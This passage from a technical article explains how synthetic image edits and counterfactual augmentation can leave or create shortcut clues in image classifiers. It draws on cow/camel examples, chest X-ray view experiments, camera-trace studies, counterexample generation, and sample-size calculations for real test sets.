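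Even if the new background is independent of the animal, the edited image may still contain traces of the old one, such as the rim that a loose mask leaves around a bird. To check for these, the researcher can train a network to predict the original background from the edited image. Because the species also helps predict the original background, the researcher should test cows and camels separately and give both original backgrounds equal weight, so that guessing gives 50% accuracy. If only a few cows were originally photographed on sand, the result for cows will be imprecise.

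Xing and colleagues ran a related test on the noise that RadCF infers from a patient's X-ray and reuses to generate the edited one. A linear classifier could recover the original viewing direction from this noise with an AUC of 96.7%. The edited X-ray could therefore contain traces of the original view, but the test doesn't measure how many.

### When editing creates a new clue

A dataset can pass these tests and still contain a shortcut. For example, it might have 100 real photographs of each of two animals, 95 of them on that animal's usual ground, plus enough synthetic images to make the four groups of animal and ground equally large.

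| | Real images | Synthetic images | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 95 | 0 | 95 |
| Cow on sand | 5 | 90 | 95 |
| Camel on grass | 5 | 90 | 95 |
| Camel on sand | 95 | 0 | 95 |

Label and ground are now independent, so predicting $Y$ from $E$ works only half of the time. Knowing whether an image is synthetic doesn't help alone either, since half of the synthetic images show cows. But knowing both the ground and whether the image is synthetic is enough to predict the animal almost perfectly. On sand, the rule "synthetic means cow, real means camel" is right for 185 of the 190 images and wrong for every real cow. The opposite rule works equally well on grass, which brings the total to 370 of 380, or 97.4%.

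People use the classifier only on real photographs, where the rule becomes "sand means camel, grass means cow", the shortcut that the synthetic images were supposed to remove. If a network can always recognise synthetic images, adding them doesn't change the best answer for a real one. Real photographs on sand still show five cows for every 95 camels, so the odds that a cow-shaped animal on sand is a cow are still 0.21, as in the earlier example.

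A researcher can detect this clue by giving the predictor of $Y$ both the ground and the origin of each image. In this case, the predictor's accuracy would rise from 50% to 97.4%.

Adding more synthetic images can't remove the clue. In *From Fake to Real*, Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2023) prove that if a dataset has this kind of correlation and keeps all its real images, the label will always depend on the combination of environment and origin (real or synthetic). Adding synthetic cows reduces real cows on grass and real cows on sand by the same factor as shares of all cow images, so the first share remains 19 times as large as the second. For camels, the share on sand is 19 times the share on grass, so the two animals' shares can't match on both grounds.

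Networks can recognise synthetic images even when people find them convincing. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Equivalence of Closed-Set Generative and Real Data Augmentation*, trained a network to distinguish real photographs in CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, from images made by a generator trained on the same dataset. The network was right more than 98% of the time. But a classifier trained only to recognise the objects in real photographs produced largely overlapping features for the two kinds of image, so a network won't necessarily use the differences between them.

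Qraitem and colleagues tried to measure the harm with photographs of dogs and birds whose backgrounds were correlated with their classes. They trained networks on different combinations of real and synthetic images, tested them on real ones, and averaged the results over several strengths of correlation.

| Training images | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Real only | 30.6 |
| Synthetic only | 51.2 |
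| Real and synthetic mixed, with equal groups | 59.5 |
| Real first, then synthetic | 59.6 |
| Synthetic first, then real | 72.6 |

Training on a mix of real and synthetic images nearly doubled worst-group accuracy, so the networks can't have relied entirely on whether an image was real or synthetic. Training on synthetic images first and real ones second raised worst-group accuracy by another 13 points. Qraitem and colleagues attribute this gain to keeping the two sources apart, so that the network can't exploit the difference between them. But training on real images first also keeps them apart, and it did no better than mixing, so part of the gain may come from the order of training.

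They also added blur, pixelation and noise to the synthetic images in a dataset of faces. This should make synthetic images easier to recognise, and so do more harm when they are mixed with real ones than when the two-stage method is used. Worst-group accuracy fell by 7.0 points with mixing and by 5.6 with the two-stage method, but the difference between these drops was well within the variation between runs. These experiments suggest that networks use signs that an image is synthetic, but don't show how much they rely on them.

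If all groups are edited in the same way, a model can't tell them apart by whether their images were edited. Suppose a program gives each of the 200 original photographs two new grounds, one grass and one sand, and the researcher trains only on the results. Each of the four groups (cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand) then contains 100 edited images and no real ones. If she adds the originals back, the ground still predicts the animal in the originals, though not in the edited images.

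The edits must also be equally thorough across images, because some programs barely alter a photograph that already has the requested ground. Of the 200 edited images on sand, 95 show cows that came from grass and 95 show camels that were already on sand, so the rule "heavily edited means cow, lightly edited means camel" would be right for 190 of them. The program should therefore replace the ground in every image, even when that means replacing sand with other sand.

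### Paired tests on chest X-rays

A researcher can also test the trained classifier by changing only the environment in an image and checking whether the prediction changes. Xing and colleagues did this for classifiers that detect pleural effusion, using the X-ray view as the environment variable. In a PA view, the X-rays pass through a standing patient from back to front, while in an AP view, which is often used when the patient can't stand, they pass from front to back.

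The researchers selected images from NIH-14, a public collection of chest X-rays, to make ten training sets with increasingly strong links between view and effusion. At the weakest level, 17.9% of PA images and 9.9% of AP images showed an effusion, so a slight correlation remained. At the strongest, the figures were 81.0% and 0.6%. They trained classifiers at each level and compared the predictions on three versions of every test image:

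- the original X-ray
- a counterfactual version in which RadCF had changed the view
- a control version, which they had flipped, slightly shifted or distorted, or varied in brightness and contrast without changing the view

Changing the view altered 11% of the predictions at the weakest level and 47% at the strongest, with an almost steady rise in between. The proportion that changed on the control images stayed flat, so the classifiers hadn't simply become more sensitive to any alteration.

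Some of the changed predictions may have been correct responses to faulty edits. When a closely related version of RadCF changed the view, the researchers' effusion classifier found the original diagnosis in only 72.6% of the edited images. But the same generator edited the test images at every level, so faulty edits probably don't explain the rise.

According to Xing and colleagues, ordinary testing would have missed the problem, because the classifiers' AUC on real images stayed between 72% and 84%. They also describe the test sets as biased, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. At the strongest level of bias, a rule that used only the view would have an AUC of about 96% on equally biased images. They may have measured AUC on less biased images or within each view. In either case, the decline in AUC would have been a warning.

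In a separate experiment, they tried to remove the shortcut by adding a copy of each training X-ray with a different view but the same label. They compared this with duplicating the rare combinations and with standard augmentation (cropping, rotation, colour changes and erasing parts of the image). These are the results at the strongest level of bias.

| Training images | AUC on real images (%) | AUC on edited images (%) | Predictions that changed with the view (%) | AUC gap between views on real images (points) |
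|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased set | 70.3 | 53.1 | 59.3 | 8.4 |
| Rare combinations duplicated | 73.4 | 58.1 | 46.8 | 3.0 |
| Standard augmentation | 71.4 | 52.8 | 65.5 | 3.6 |
| Counterfactual copies added | 71.2 | 68.3 | 11.5 | 7.1 |

Counterfactual copies did far better on the two measures that use edited images, but duplicating rare combinations gave the best results on the two that use only real images. The differences in AUC on real images are no larger than the variation between runs, so there's no clear evidence that the counterfactual copies improved predictions for real patients.

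This pattern could arise because the classifier treats real and generated images differently. The new training set kept the biased originals, in which 81% of PA images showed an effusion. The counterfactual PA images came from AP originals, so only 0.6% of them showed one. A classifier could learn to associate effusion with the PA view in real images and with the AP view in generated ones. Given a real PA image and its generated AP version, it would predict an effusion in both. The paired test would show no change, even though the classifier relied on the view for every real patient.

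Xing and colleagues note that a classifier could appear robust by learning to match the edits of the generator that supplied its training images. According to the paper's appendix, they therefore used different versions of RadCF for augmentation and auditing. In both versions, they adapted the part of the model that turns noise into a compressed image, and in the auditing version they also adapted the part that translates between compressed images and pixels. The main text, however, names the auditing version for both tasks. The two versions have the same basic design, so they may leave similar traces in the images. Auditing with an unrelated type of generator would be a stricter test.

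The existing controls show how classifiers respond to ordinary alterations, but they contain no traces of a generator. Another useful control would be to pass each X-ray through RadCF without changing its view. A classifier that relied on the combination of view and origin would often change its prediction on these images.

The proportion of changed predictions is also hard to interpret without accuracy, since a classifier that labels every patient healthy has a proportion of zero. At the weakest level of bias, duplicating rare combinations raised this proportion from 7.0% to 21.4%, even though there was little correlation to learn. This may be because the extra images moved more scores close to the decision threshold, where a small alteration can change the prediction.

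### Clues nobody listed

All of these tests require someone to name the environment variable, but some differences between environments are invisible to people. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, studied vision encoders, networks that turn images into vectors for use in other tasks. Simple classifiers could predict the camera's make, the exposure time and the strength of JPEG compression from these vectors far better than chance.

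Such traces can become shortcuts because people photograph different subjects with different equipment and settings. In a large web collection, for example, pictures with captions about football tended to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land.

To test whether such correlations cause the sensitivity, the researchers assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 JPEG settings. They saved a chosen proportion of the class's images with that setting and the rest with random settings. As the proportion rose, networks trained on the images became better at recognising JPEG settings, and the settings interfered more with object recognition. The networks also became better at identifying the camera's make and aperture, which the researchers had not manipulated.

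With entirely random settings, JPEG recognition was close to chance and worse than for a network trained on the original images. Randomizing the settings is a noise intervention on a variable most people wouldn't think to list.

Even if the camera can be predicted from an encoder's output, the encoder's other results may not depend on the camera. Stojnić and colleagues therefore also tested how well encoders match photographs taken with different types of camera, such as smartphones and digital cameras. They compared success when the wrong candidates came from the same type of camera as the query with success when they came from a different type. If camera traces had no influence, success should be the same in both cases.

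A cow cut out of a Swiss photograph and pasted onto sand still has traces of the original camera in its pixels. A researcher can check for such clues by training a model to predict the label from the file's metadata, such as camera model and compression. Saving every image with a random JPEG setting may hide some of these clues. Stojnić and colleagues found that training with a combination of blur, colour changes and conversion to grey greatly reduced sensitivity to both processing and camera traces.

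These checks still depend on metadata that somebody recorded. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, instead use the classifier to find unknown clues:

1. A program alters a training image until the classifier changes its answer.
2. A judge compares the two images and decides whether the feature that defines the label has really changed.
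3. If it hasn't, the altered image joins the training set with its original label.
4. The researchers retrain the classifier and repeat the process.

Suppose the classifier changes its answer from "serious" to "smiling" when the program adds a copyright mark but leaves the face alone. The judge doesn't need to have suspected copyright marks beforehand. In a dataset of egg follicles from rat ovaries, the program initially changed the follicle's size, which is only correlated with its stage of development. After retraining, the program changed the inner layer of cells, which defines the stage.

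The table gives accuracy averaged equally over the groups. For the first four datasets, the researchers used 1,000 images with a strong spurious correlation.

| Average group accuracy (%) | Original classifier | Best rival method | Generated counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | 51.1 | 78.6 | 94.5 |
| Smiles, with copyright marks | 51.3 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Blond hair | 72.7 | 77.5 | 79.1 |
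| Tumour tissue | 55.3 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Follicles | 65.9 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

In most of the experiments, the judge was a network trained on data without the artificial correlation. Someone who had such a network could use it as the classifier. A human judge also improved the classifier for squares, while random judgments reduced its accuracy to chance. The human judges saw the original and altered images side by side, so they were not relabelling blind.

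Failing to find a suspicious clue is only weak evidence that none exists. When Bender and colleagues altered the squares with an older program, accuracy stayed at 51.1%, even though the classifier was relying almost entirely on the background.

The original method is also slow, producing about one altered square image every 50 seconds. Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, increased this to about 64 per second by changing an encoder's vector along one direction at a time. They can find these directions from variation between images, without a list of attributes. A person can then judge a cluster of similar changes at once. On the squares, the faster method closed 76 to 83% of the gap between the original classifier's accuracy and 100%, compared with 89% for the slower one. Bender and Morik tested it only on squares and portraits, and their encoder for the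 squares had learned to measure background brightness, so the clue was not entirely unknown.

### A small set of real photographs

The best check is a test set in which someone really changed the environment, as in ObjectNet's photographs of household objects. Such photographs include changes that nobody thought to list. They contain no artifacts from an image generator, and their labels don't depend on another classifier. Existing photographs of cows on sand are a weaker check, because those cows may differ from the ones people usually photograph on pasture.

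A small test set is enough to show that a classifier relies entirely on the ground. In the earlier example, a classifier that uses shape recognises 80% of cows on sand, while one that uses only the ground recognises none. Ten photographs of cows on sand would almost certainly distinguish them. Detecting smaller effects takes many more photographs. The table gives approximately how many are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% significance level, using different cows on each ground.

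| Accuracy on grass | Accuracy on sand | Photographs needed on each ground |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 36 |
| 80% | 65% | 135 |
| 80% | 75% | 1,090 |

Worst-group accuracy is particularly unreliable in small test sets. If a classifier's true accuracy is 80% in all four groups and each group has 25 photographs, the lowest of the four measured accuracies will average about 72% by chance. Deciding in advance which groups to compare is safer.

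Photographing the same cows on both grass and sand usually requires fewer animals, because differences between cows matter less. If a classifier recognises ten cows only on grass and one only on sand, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 1.2% of the time. If none of 50 cows gets a different prediction after the move, the true rate of changed predictions could still be as high as 6%, at 95% confidence. These calculations assume independent cases, so they don't apply to 50 photographs of one cow on one beach.

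A set of this kind could show whether the counterfactual copies in the X-ray experiment helped. If 100 patients had both an AP and a PA image, and the rates from the edited images also held for real ones, about 59 predictions would change with the untreated classifier and 12 with the one trained on counterfactual copies. Even 100 patients would be enough to show a difference that large clearly. The researchers would also need pairs of X-rays of the same patient taken from the same direction, to see how often predictions change without a change of view.
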